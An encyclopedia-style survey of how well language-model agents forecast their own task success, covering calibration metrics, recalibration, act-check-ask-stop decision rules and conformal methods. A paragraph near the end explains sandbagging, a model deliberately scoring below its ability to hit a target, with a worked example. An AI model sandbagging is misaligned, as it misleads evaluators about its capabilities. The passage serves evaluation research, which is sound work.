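# Calibration of language-model agents about whether their own actions will succeed

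## What it means for an agent to predict its own success

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files, and sees the result of each action before taking the next. People who give an agent a task would like to know whether it will succeed, and they can ask the agent to estimate the probability. These forecasts are calibrated if they match how often the agent succeeds, so that it completes about 70% of the tasks to which it assigns a 70% probability. Most of the research on whether agents are calibrated in this sense dates from 2025 and 2026.

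*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) begins with a software engineer who has to fix an error in an authentication service. Before she delegates the job to a coding agent, she asks how likely it is to succeed. The estimate is 72%, because the issue is clear and the error message points to the problem. While the agent works, a second agent checks its progress and estimates 78%. A reviewing agent then reads the finished patch and estimates 92%. Another reviewer, told to look for bugs, still estimates 85%, but the patch fails.

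One failure does not show that a forecast of 92% was wrong, because about one in twelve patches with that forecast should fail. Forecasts can only be shown to be too high by comparing them with results over many tasks. Over the 100 programming tasks in this study, the forecasts from GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were each too high on average.

An attempt is one complete run of an agent at one task, ending in success or failure (many authors call it a "rollout" or "trajectory"). An in-advance estimate is the probability of success that an agent states before its first action on a task. A mid-task estimate is made during the work but still concerns the final outcome. An after-the-fact estimate is the probability that finished work is correct, stated before anyone knows the result. The engineer's 72%, 78% and 92% include one estimate of each kind. All are stated confidences,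 which means the model writes the number out. Other methods compute a number from the model's internals.

In this study, a fresh agent estimated the chance of success, using the same underlying model as the agent that did the work. It could read the code but not change it. Before the work began, it saw the task description and the repository. A quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, it saw the actions so far, and afterwards it saw the code with the patch applied. "Its own success" therefore means the success of an agent built on the same model. This design is useful because it holds the model fixed while the information changes. An agent that pauses during its own work to rate itself is in a somewhat different position, so results from one setup may not apply to the other.

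### From knowing an answer to finishing a task

The idea of a model predicting its own success predates language-model agents. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, before proposing any answer. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from the model and used the fraction that were correct as the training target. They also tried asking the model in words how confidently it could answer, but early experiments showed no major gain. So they added an extra output, a "value head", and read P(IK) from it at the last word of the question. The original P(IK) was therefore mostly a trained readout rather than a stated confidence, a difference that can be obscured when later work cites it as a precedent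 for asking agents in words.

The same researchers studied P(True), the probability a model gives that a specific proposed answer is correct. The estimate an agent makes before attempting a task developed from P(IK), and the estimate it makes afterward developed from P(True).

P(IK) also moved with what the model had in front of it. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. With a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame placed before the question, it was 78%. Kaddour and colleagues make this dependence explicit in their extension to agents, P(IS), the probability that "I succeed":

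P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | I)

Here I is the information available when the agent is asked, such as a task description, a half-finished attempt or a completed patch. P(IS) can vary with I for the same task, so a good forecaster's estimate should change as I grows.

P(IS) is harder to predict than P(IK) for several reasons. An answer to a trivia question is one output, while an agent's attempt is a chain of decisions in which intermediate errors propagate to the final outcome (Bouchard, 2026, *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*). Much of the chain also comes from outside the model. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park et al., 2026) describes an attempt as alternating between actions, which the model chooses, and observations, which come from a tool, a database or a user. The agent sees the state of the database only through the tools it calls. The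 paper adds up the uncertainty over an attempt using one term for the action and another for the observation in each turn. Answering a question is the special case with a single action and no observation after it.

Observations can help an agent as well as harm it. A flight-booking agent that does not know the traveller's dates or budget can ask, so its initial uncertainty may be large but a poor predictor of whether the booking will succeed. Unlike a forecast of whether it will answer a trivia question correctly, the agent's forecast of success therefore has to include a forecast of what it will manage to find out.

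Chance also limits how well an agent can predict its own success. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on 15 models five times on each task. They set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in the choice of words, to zero wherever the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every run, because small numerical differences and varying server load are enough to change the course of an attempt. Whether an agent "can" do such a task therefore has no yes-or-no answer. If it solves a task on three runs in five, the best advance estimate is 60%, and more self-knowledge would not improve that estimate.

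### Measuring an estimate

Suppose an agent takes on ten tasks and solves four, with these invented in-advance estimates:

| Stated estimate | Tasks | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Let c be the agent's estimated probability of success and y the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Perfect calibration means P(y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p that the agent uses. The estimates in every row of the table fail this condition, and four measures describe how large the failure is or what form it takes.

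*Overconfidence* is the mean estimate minus the base rate, the share of all tasks that the agent solves. The mean estimate is 0.72 and the base rate 0.40, so overconfidence is 0.32.

*Expected calibration error (ECE)* sorts the estimates into groups of similar size and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |mean estimate in the group − success rate in the group|

where n is the number of tasks in the group and N the number overall. The ten tasks give 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.32. This equals the overconfidence only because all three groups err on the same side. If the agent were too modest about some tasks and too bold about others, the errors would cancel in the first measure and add up in the second.

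ECE also depends on how the tasks are grouped. With each of the ten tasks in its own group, the same estimates have an ECE of 0.44. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn that the choice of groups can change which of two methods looks better.

*AUROC* measures discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

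AUROC = P(c of a success > c of a failure) + ½ P(the two are equal)

Pairing each of the four successes with each of the six failures gives 24 pairs. The success has the higher estimate in 17, the failure has the higher estimate in 1, and the two tie in 6. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (17 + 3)/24, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The half credit matters for agents because they tend to state round numbers, which makes ties more likely. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print omits the half credit for ties. Taken literally, it would give 0.71 for these estimates and 0 for an agent that always states the same number.

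*The Brier score* is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

For the ten tasks, the score is 2.72/10 = 0.272. The scoring rule is "strictly proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability.

The invented agent's Brier score of 0.272 is worse than the 0.24 that a forecaster with no knowledge of individual tasks would get by predicting 0.4 every time, even though the agent ranks the tasks well and the constant forecaster does not rank them at all. The meteorologist Allan Murphy decomposed the Brier score into a penalty for miscalibration (here 0.122), minus a credit for separating likely successes from likely failures (0.090), plus a term fixed by the base rate (0.240). The agent does worse than the constant forecaster because the penalty for its inflated predictions is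 larger than its credit for separating the tasks.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing the tasks an agent will solve from those it will fail. Suppose an agent solves 35% of its tasks, as GPT-5.2-Codex did in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, and two forecasters each give the same estimate for every task without looking at it. The first always states 0.35 and is calibrated, while the second always states 0.73, the average estimate that model gave after attempting the tasks, and is overconfident.

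| Forecast | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.35 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2275 |
| Always 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.5 | about 0.372 |

For a constant forecast c at base rate p, the Brier score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². This is 0.2275 in the first row, where c = p, and 0.1444 higher in the second. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between tasks, because it gives them all the same forecast. A low ECE without an AUROC is therefore weak evidence of an agent's self-knowledge. Brier scores are comparable only at similar base rates, because an agent that fails 95% of the time can score below 0.05 by always forecasting a 5% chance of success.

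Calibration and discrimination can also vary separately in real models. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia alone and tested it on arithmetic, AUROC was already 0.93, with a Brier score of 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training raised AUROC only to 0.99 but cut the Brier score to 0.042. The model trained on trivia could already rank arithmetic questions by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but the probabilities it gave were inaccurate. Rabanser and colleagues tested models from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that calibration had improved noticeably in the recent ones. Discrimination had not improved on GAIA, a set of research and web-browsing tasks, and was worse in some of the newest models.

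### What recalibration can repair

Wrong numbers on a good ranking are the easier fault to fix. Recalibration corrects stated probabilities afterwards with data on past outcomes, without changing their order. Someone who had seen enough of the invented agent's record would read its 0.9 as 0.75, its 0.7 as 0.25 and its 0.4 as 0. ECE falls to 0, AUROC stays at 0.83, and the Brier score drops from 0.272 to 0.15, now far better than the constant forecast. (With only ten tasks, and the correction fitted on the same ten, this flatters the method; in practice one needs separate data.)

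A common version is Platt scaling, which fits a single S-shaped curve from stated estimates to outcomes. In experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, it lowered the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's after-the-fact estimates from 0.42 to 0.01. But their AUROC stayed at 0.58, close to guessing, because a rising curve cannot change it. With so little signal, the fitted curve probably moves most estimates close to the base rate, making them nearly the same as those of the "always 0.35" forecaster.

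Recalibration also cannot separate tasks to which the agent gave the same probability. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave 99% for nearly every task in advance, so there is almost no ranking of tasks for recalibration to preserve.

The other limit is that past outcomes must resemble future ones. When the invented agent reports 0.7, it succeeds 25% of the time on this mix of tasks, but on easier work it might succeed 60% of the time. Kadavath and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained P(IK) on trivia and then tested it on guessing the last word of a passage. The trained readout gave low values to everything and was badly calibrated. Their models were also badly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the same temperature adjustment largely fixed this on three different evaluations. A correction should therefore be tested each time it is applied to a new kind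 of task.

### Why an estimate can rank attempts correctly

An agent can have a high AUROC without being able to tell which of its attempts at a given task will succeed. For example, an agent might succeed on nine of ten attempts at an easy task and one of ten at a hard task. If it states 90% confidence for every easy attempt and 10% for every hard one, its calibration is perfect and its AUROC over the twenty attempts is 0.90, but its predictions don't distinguish the failed attempt at the easy task from the nine successes.

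In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) argues that an estimate may rank attempts correctly because the task is easy, because the current attempt is going well, or because the episode has reached a stage that indicates the outcome. An estimate shows foresight about the attempt itself only when it responds to how that attempt is going.

The stage of the episode is the least obvious of these. Successful attempts usually stop when they reach the goal, while failing ones often continue until they run out of steps, so an attempt still running at a late step is probably failing. An estimate that simply fell with every step would therefore appear to predict success well. In a text simulation of household tasks, the stated confidence of an untrained agent on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, had an AUROC of 0.74 over all steps, while the step count alone had an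 AUROC of 0.82.

A pooled AUROC compares any step of any successful attempt with any step of any failed one, so it mixes the effects of task difficulty, the stage of the attempt and foresight about the attempt. Restricting the comparisons separates these effects. Replacing each estimate with the average for its task leaves only the ranking of tasks by difficulty. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task removes difficulty, and comparing them at the same step number also removes stage, leaving foresight about the attempt. Same-task comparisons leave less data, because only tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails can contribute. Hathidara devised these comparisons to find out which kind of ranking a training method improves.

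An estimate made before an attempt can only rank tasks by difficulty, because there is no attempt yet to assess. That ranking is what a user needs when deciding which tasks to hand over. But it may reflect what is hard for models or people in general, which an agent can learn without learning anything about itself.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, depends on the model as well as the question. They compared two models of the same size and architecture but different training data. On trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, P(IK) averaged 46% for A and 41% for B. On questions that only B answered correctly, it averaged 41% for A and 48% for B. Each model was more confident on the questions that only it answered correctly, so P(IK) partly reflected what that particular model knew. But a gap of about six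 points is small, and most of what P(IK) captured on these questions was common to both models.

### The success of a step and the success of the task

An agent can estimate its chance of completing a task by multiplying together the chances that each step succeeds. If a task has 50 steps and each has a 98% chance of success, the estimate is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. This explains why an agent that rarely fails at any single step can still fail most long tasks. However, the calculation assumes that every step must succeed and that the outcome of one step doesn't affect the chances of another, and agents often violate these assumptions.

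One is that the steps are independent. Lin and colleagues give a counterexample with a two-step task in which a single fair coin decides both steps. An agent that states 50% at each step is perfectly calibrated about steps. Multiplying gives 25% for the task. If both steps succeed on heads, the true figure is 50%; if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, it is 0. In general, for steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ,

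P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

and nothing in the separate step estimates reveals ρ. Multiplication does become exact if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier ones did, but that is a different number from the step's overall success rate.

Few studies have directly measured which way the error from multiplying step success rates runs in practice. In a text simulation of household tasks, Lin and colleagues found positive dependence for both models they tried, meaning that a step was more likely to succeed when all the earlier steps had. Multiplying the steps' success rates therefore underestimated the chance that every step would succeed. In chains of linked questions, the effect appeared in only one of four conditions, and only barely. If positive dependence is typical, it cannot explain a large overestimate from multiplying an agent's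 stated confidences, and the confidences themselves may be too high.

Agents can recover from failed steps, which the other assumption rules out. An agent that opens the wrong file can then open the right one, and a command that fails can succeed on a second try. Conversely, an agent can take steps that each look sensible while working towards a patch that fixes the wrong thing. Hathidara argues that the correctness of a single step is not well defined on long tasks, because many paths lead to the goal.

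If a step counts as successful whenever it leaves the task solvable, then by definition the probabilities of success at each step multiply to give the probability of completing the task. But Lin and colleagues point out that judging whether a half-finished task is still solvable is the original forecasting problem.

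## How a success estimate should guide the choice to act, check, ask or stop

An agent that can estimate its chance of success still has to decide what to do with the number. The simplest decision is whether to attempt a task at all. Let p be the probability of success, R the reward for success and C the cost of failure. If declining earns nothing, an attempt is worth pR − (1 − p)C on average, which is positive when

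p > C/(R + C)

If a failure costs as much as a success earns, the agent should attempt any task it is more likely than not to complete. If a failure costs nine times as much, the threshold rises to 90%. An agent that drafts text for a human to read can therefore sensibly attempt tasks it will probably fail, while an agent that changes a customer database usually can't. (The rule assumes that a dollar lost weighs as much as a dollar gained. An agent averse to risk needs a higher p.)

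### What a policy for choosing tasks earns

Suppose an agent receives many offers of work and can solve a share f of them. It accepts a share TPR (the true positive rate) of the tasks it can solve and a share FPR (the false positive rate) of those it can't. Its expected profit per offered task is

f · TPR · R − (1 − f) · FPR · C

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered language models paid coding contracts that earned $1 for success and lost $1 for failure. Each model would succeed on half of the contracts, so accepting all of them or declining all of them would earn nothing on average. A model that accepted only the contracts it would complete successfully would earn an average of $0.50 per offer.

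The formula can separate the loss that recalibration removes from the loss that remains because the estimates discriminate weakly between solvable and unsolvable contracts. For example, an agent might estimate a 0.9 chance of success for some contracts and 0.7 for the rest. If the 0.9 group contains 60% of the solvable contracts and 40% of the unsolvable ones, and its true success rate is 60%, then the true rate in the 0.7 group is 40%. The AUROC of these estimates is 0.60, close to the 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2-Codex after it finished its work.

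| Agent | Profit per offer, C = 1 | Profit per offer, C = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes its stated 0.9 and 0.7 at face value | 0 | −0.50 |
| Uses the recalibrated 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Has perfect foresight | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With C = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and both stated numbers exceed it, so the overconfident agent accepts every contract. After recalibration it accepts only the better group (TPR = 0.6, FPR = 0.4) and earns 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10. Recalibration therefore recovers a fifth of the available profit, and only better discrimination could recover the other 0.40.

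With C = 2, the threshold is two thirds, and the recalibrated agent declines every offer, so it does no work. Recalibration still helps more than before, because it avoids a loss of 0.50 per offer. Its benefit grows as the penalty for failure rises, but with a signal this weak, the most it can do is make the agent decline.

### Choosing between four options

Most agents can do more than accept or decline. For example, a coding agent with a finished patch can release it, check it, hand the task to a human or drop it. Here, the reward is 1 if the patch works and the penalty is 1 if the agent releases it broken.

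The human succeeds 95% of the time and asking deducts 0.3 from the payoff, so asking is worth 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.3 = 0.6 whatever the agent's own chance of success, p. Checking deducts 0.12, catches 75% of failures before they do harm and never rejects a working patch. The other 25% of failures still do harm, so checking is worth p − 0.25(1 − p) − 0.12, or 1.25p − 0.37.

| Option | Expected value | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.8 | At p = 0.9 |
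|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 2p − 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Check | 1.25p − 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.755 |
| Ask | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent should ask when its success estimate is below about 0.78, check when it is between 0.78 and 0.84, and act when it is above 0.84. It should never stop while this human is available. Without the human, it should stop below about 0.30 and check between 0.30 and 0.84.

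Checking is best only in a narrow range of p, and small changes to the check would eliminate that range. If running the check subtracted more than 0.15 from the payoff, or if it wrongly rejected more than about 4% of working patches, either asking or acting would be at least as good as checking at every value of p.

Now suppose the agent's true chance of success is 0.6 but it believes 0.85. By its own estimate, acting is worth 0.70, checking 0.69 and asking 0.60. It therefore acts and earns 0.2 on average, when asking would have earned 0.6. Its choice is correct given its belief, which is roughly how Barkan and colleagues describe the models that accepted too many contracts. Overconfidence can also be harmless. An agent that believes its chance is 0.7 when it is really 0.3 still asks, and loses nothing. Expected calibration error counts both gaps, and the harmless one is larger (0.4 compared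 with 0.25).

### When a question is worth asking

In the coding example, asking means giving the task away. An agent can also ask a question or look something up, then do the work itself. If this raises its chance of success from p to p′, and the agent would attempt the task either way, doing so is worthwhile when (p′ − p)(R + C) > k, where k is the loss from asking or looking. The agent therefore needs to forecast its chance of success both with and without the answer.

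*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gives the model both numbers directly. In its question-answering task, each time step multiplies the value of a correct answer by a factor r, and retrieving a document takes one step. The model should retrieve only if r times its chance of answering correctly with the document exceeds its chance without it. At r = 0.9, a document that raises the chance from 0.60 to 0.70 is worth retrieving (0.63 against 0.60), but one that raises it to 0.65 is not (0.585 against 0.60).

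An agent can sometimes act without asking even when it is unsure what a user wants. If a colleague needs a meeting room for six or perhaps ten people, and a room for twelve is free, the agent can book it. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for such cases: the agent should act if one action is acceptable under every reading of the request, ask if each reading is feasible but no action suits them all, and propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints if the request can't be met. The models tested could recognise cases that needed a question or a change, but they also asked or proposed changes when an acceptable action already existed. A better-calibrated estimate of p wouldn't by itself correct that, because the mistake is about whether the user's answer would change the action.

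### Stopping midway

During a long attempt, the agent must choose again after every step whether to act, check, ask or stop. It should base each choice on the chance of eventual success, the effort still needed and the value of the alternatives, not on the effort already spent.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, study a rule for models that write out their reasoning. After each token, the model stops if the estimated probability that its final answer will be correct is below the value of a fallback, such as a stronger model. They prove that with perfect knowledge of that probability, the rule does at least as well as always finishing or deciding once, before starting, whether to answer. In tests on competition mathematics, a small model, Phi-3, answered 16% of problems correctly. When it withheld 90% of its answers, 64% of the rest were correct under this rule,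 compared with 34% under the baseline methods.

Stopping as soon as the fallback is worth more than the current chance of success isn't guaranteed to beat a single decision made later in the attempt, because an attempt that looks poor can recover. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0, and the fallback is worth 0.6. An agent with a 0.5 chance of success would stop under this rule. But suppose one more step, such as running a test, would move the estimate to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. If the agent takes that step and uses the fallback only if the estimate falls to 0.1, its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. It should therefore continue if taking the step lowers the reward by less than 0.15.

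If an agent estimates a 0.5 chance of success, and a step that gathers information is equally likely to move that estimate to 0.9 or 0.1, the average estimate after the step is still 0.5. The step is useful because the agent can choose its next action based on the result. This probably matters more for agents than for models that only write text, since a single tool result can provide a lot of information.

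### Bayesian self-escalation

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out the trade-off between stopping and waiting for a small "junior" model that can hand its work to a stronger "senior" one. The junior produces a signal eₜ at each step t, such as the spread of its probabilities over the next token. Its running belief Bₜ is the probability, given all signals so far, that its finished answer would be correct. The belief starts at the base rate π and changes by Bayes' rule:

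log(Bₜ/(1 − Bₜ)) = log(π/(1 − π)) + λ(e₁) + … + λ(eₜ)

Here λ(e) is the logarithm of how many times more often the signal e occurs in successful attempts than in failed ones. A signal twice as common in successes doubles the odds, which raises a success estimate from 0.60 to 0.75. The values of λ have to come from past attempts with known outcomes, because a model can assign high probability to each word in a wrong answer.

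Let L be the cost of a wrong answer, γ the cost of escalation, q the senior's chance of success and κ the cost of each junior step, with T steps in all. Escalating now costs γ + (1 − q)L on average. Finishing alone costs (T − t)κ + (1 − Bₜ)L. The junior should prefer escalation to finishing when

Bₜ < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

The coding example gives the same answer through a different calculation. An error there forfeits a reward of 1 and incurs a penalty of 1, so L = 2. With q = 0.95, γ = 0.3 and no steps left, the threshold is 0.80, the point at which asking and acting are worth the same.

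This one-step threshold leaves out the option to escalate later. To find the optimal policy, one works backwards from the final step, comparing escalating now with taking one more step and then choosing optimally. Shaikh proves that this policy also uses a threshold on the belief at each step. A higher belief now makes a higher belief next time more likely, so the expected loss from continuing falls as the belief rises, while the loss from escalating stays the same.

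The two rules can differ greatly. Shaikh simulated 40,000 queries of 40 steps each, with penalties of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for escalation and 0.002 for each step.

| Policy | Accuracy | Cost of steps and escalation per query |
|---|---|---|
| Junior only | 60.1% | 0.080 |
| Senior only | 90.1% | 0.150 |
| One-step threshold | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| Best constant threshold | 95.8% | 0.111 |
| Optimal stopping | 96.0% | 0.111 |

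The one-step rule's threshold begins at 0.83, well above the starting belief of 0.60, so the rule escalated 62% of queries after the first token. Because another look at the evidence carries almost no penalty, the optimal threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, where it jumps to 0.75. A constant threshold, tuned in advance, did nearly as well as the full calculation. The accuracies above the senior's 90% deserve no weight, as Shaikh acknowledges, because the simulated senior was equally good at every query, however hard.

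In practice the junior has only an estimate B̂ₜ of the correct belief. Shaikh shows that if it uses the one-step threshold to choose between escalating and finishing, its average excess cost is at most

L × E|Bₜ − B̂ₜ|

For the coding agent that estimated a 0.85 chance of success when the true chance was 0.6, the bound on the loss is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the actual loss was 0.4. This bound fails at other thresholds, where even a tiny error can make the agent choose a much worse option.

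Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a cleverer decision rule. Shaikh uses "calibration" to mean how close an estimate is to Bₜ, the best estimate that the signals allow. A low ECE doesn't ensure this closeness, so Shaikh recommends minimising the Brier score and treating a high ECE as a warning sign.

The bound also does not cover losses from a weak signal. The recalibrated contractor with an AUROC of 0.60 makes the best use of its two groups and has no excess cost in this sense, but it earns 0.10 when perfect foresight would earn 0.50. The conclusion therefore holds for a fixed signal, and finding a better signal may be worth more than calibration or a better rule.

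Confident failures are especially harmful. When Shaikh gave 30% of the simulated failures the signals of successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, when the junior should have escalated more.

Shaikh also tested the idea on real models, using 257 short Python problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B as the junior and the 7B version as the senior. The AUROC of the running belief rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. The theory assumes that the signals are independent of each other given the outcome, so enough steps would make the belief certain, but in this test it stayed far from certain.

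With a constant threshold of 0.5, the junior 1.5B model handed over 37% of the problems to the 7B model, on average 29% of the way through its answer. Accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.7%, and the two models together generated 2% fewer tokens than the junior alone. Letting the junior finish every answer before deciding gave about the same accuracy but took 41% more tokens than the junior alone. Token counts overstate the savings because each token from the 7B model takes much more compute than one from the 1.5B model. The test covered only one pair of models writing single answers without tools, and it did not include the optimal-stopping schedule.

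An agent that judges its helper by an overall success rate will overvalue help on the tasks where it is most likely to ask for it. The senior solved 80.9% of all the problems but only 54 (56%) of the 97 that the junior had failed. With the coding example's stakes and fee, asking a helper who succeeds 56% of the time has an expected value of about −0.19, which is worse than stopping.

### Asking before a single step

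An older approach checks before each action whether the agent knows what to do next, and needs no forecast for the whole task. It began with *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), which gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter.

A language model first proposes four next actions, and the method adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the method reads the probability the model gives to each letter. These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so the method sets the cut-off using conformal prediction, a statistical technique.

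The researchers collect scenarios, 400 in their experiments, and label the correct action in each. For a target success rate of 85%, the basic method finds the cut-off that the correct action's probability met in 341 of the 400. Ren and colleagues set it slightly more cautiously so that one calibration set can serve for many later scenarios. In a new scenario, every action whose probability is at or above the cut-off goes into a set. If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a human to choose.

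Suppose the cut-off is 0.2. A robot that gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30 asks, because both are above the cut-off, while one that gives them 0.90 and 0.05 acts. If the new scenario comes from the same distribution as the labelled ones, the set of actions above the cut-off contains the correct action at least 85% of the time. The human picks the correct action whenever it is in the set, so the robot chooses correctly at least 85% of the time.

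The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model's probabilities, but a poor model produces larger sets and asks for help more often. In an office-kitchen task with a target of 85%, plans based on PaLM 2 were correct 87% of the time and needed help in 67% of cases. Plans based on GPT-3.5, which favoured some answer letters over others, were also correct 87% of the time but needed help in 86% of cases.

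For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each labelled sequence by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step. They calibrate the cut-off on those minimums and apply it at every step. The guarantee covers the whole sequence, without multiplying step probabilities or assuming that the steps are independent. The method can require a lot of human help. On a food-sorting task with a target of 75%, the robot completed 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help, but it asked at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials.

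The guarantee holds only if the human answers correctly, the text given to the model describes the scene fully, and the robot can carry out what it chooses. In the kitchen, PaLM 2's plans were right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The success rate is also an average over scenarios, so a robot can meet an 85% target while failing much more than 15% of the time on one kind of instruction.

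The method also needs someone to label correct next actions. Ren and colleagues allow for several acceptable actions, but the labels are harder to define for a programming task with many ways to reach a working patch. If two acceptable actions are both in the set, the robot still asks for help, a needless question that Li and colleagues' rule would avoid. The user also sets a target success rate without specifying how much a person's time is worth, so the robot may ask a question even when the interruption is worse than the error it prevents.

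Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions or relax the assumptions. *LBAP* (2024) adds a check on whether each proposed action is feasible and uses Bayesian inference to bring the planner's confidence closer to its actual success. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) works without access to the model's probabilities. The method asks a system the same question several times, ranks the answers by frequency and has a human check a small sample of the top answers.

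Mouzouni summarises each system by a "reliability level", the number of checked questions on which the most frequent answer was right, divided by one more than the number checked. GPT-4.1 scored 94.6% on grade-school mathematics. The reliability level is close to a base rate, so it can help someone choose a system for a type of task but not decide which individual tasks to hand over. The size of the answer set, by contrast, varies by question. But if the model never produces a correct answer to a question, no set of its answers can contain one, and coverage falls short by the share of such questions. Despite the paper's title, the experiments used single questions, not agents that act over many steps.

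The assumption that new cases resemble the labelled ones is probably the hardest to maintain. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) adjusts the method for changes in the mixture of cases, and the adjusted version kept its coverage on synthetic data where the standard version did not. Agents can break the assumption even when the tasks stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) considers a model that is calibrated while answering alone, then deployed where it reads other agents' answers. The model's probabilities shift towards those answers, and the guarantee no longer holds. Anyone who controls the other agents' answers can cause this deliberately.

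## Forecasts made before the first action

Before its first action, an agent can base a forecast only on the task description and what it learned in training about similar tasks. Researchers have compared these forecasts with results on short programming problems and longer command-line tasks. They have also asked agents how much computation or time a task will take.

### Short programming problems

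Before offering models the coding contracts described in the previous section, Barkan and colleagues ran a simpler experiment (December 2025). They used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems that each describe a function to write and come with automatic tests for the code. They first showed a model a problem, told it not to write a solution, and asked for its chance of solving the problem in one attempt, as a single percentage. In a separate conversation, they gave the same model the problem and had it write the function. The model therefore had no code to judge when it gave its estimate, and the estimate couldn't influence the attempt.

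The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, and the newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They were told in the prompt that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake, and were asked to consider their answers carefully. All of them were still overconfident, but most did better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve.

Barkan and colleagues ordered the models in each family by their average score on four benchmarks. Only the Claude models' forecasts improved with capability. The models' overconfidence fell at every step, and their AUROC tended to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend in either measure. But most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

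Overconfidence can fall without any gain in self-knowledge if a model succeeds more often. For example, if a model and its successor both give estimates averaging 85%, but the success rate rises from 40% to 50%, overconfidence falls from 45 points to 35. Higher success rates may account for part of the Claude trend, but this effect can't explain the rise in AUROC, which doesn't depend on the average estimate.

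The researchers turned off hidden reasoning by setting the reasoning budget to zero for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4 and the Claude Sonnet models from 3.7 to 4.5. Otherwise, a model could work out the whole solution to a problem this short in its chain of thought before replying, and its percentage would be an after-the-fact estimate.

The results for these models therefore come from a mode that many users wouldn't choose for difficult code. The prompt also didn't tell a model that it would have to write the function without reasoning, so a model that accurately forecast its usual performance with reasoning could look overconfident. This can't fully explain the overconfidence, because the later contract offers specified a single attempt with no chain of thought, and the models still overestimated their chances.

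Forecast accuracy also affects whether evaluators can detect sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below one's ability on a test. To hit a target score, a model must accurately predict which questions it can answer. Suppose a model aims for 50 out of 100 by trying to answer 50 questions it predicts it will get right and deliberately failing the rest. If only 70% of those predictions are correct, it scores 35. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to undershoot their targets in this way by enough for evaluators to notice.

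### Longer tasks at the command line

Tasks with many steps largely avoid the problem of hidden reasoning, because a model can't solve them by reasoning alone when the solution depends on files and command outputs it hasn't seen. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) collected forecasts for tasks of this kind, in which an agent types commands to configure a server, repair a code repository or process data.

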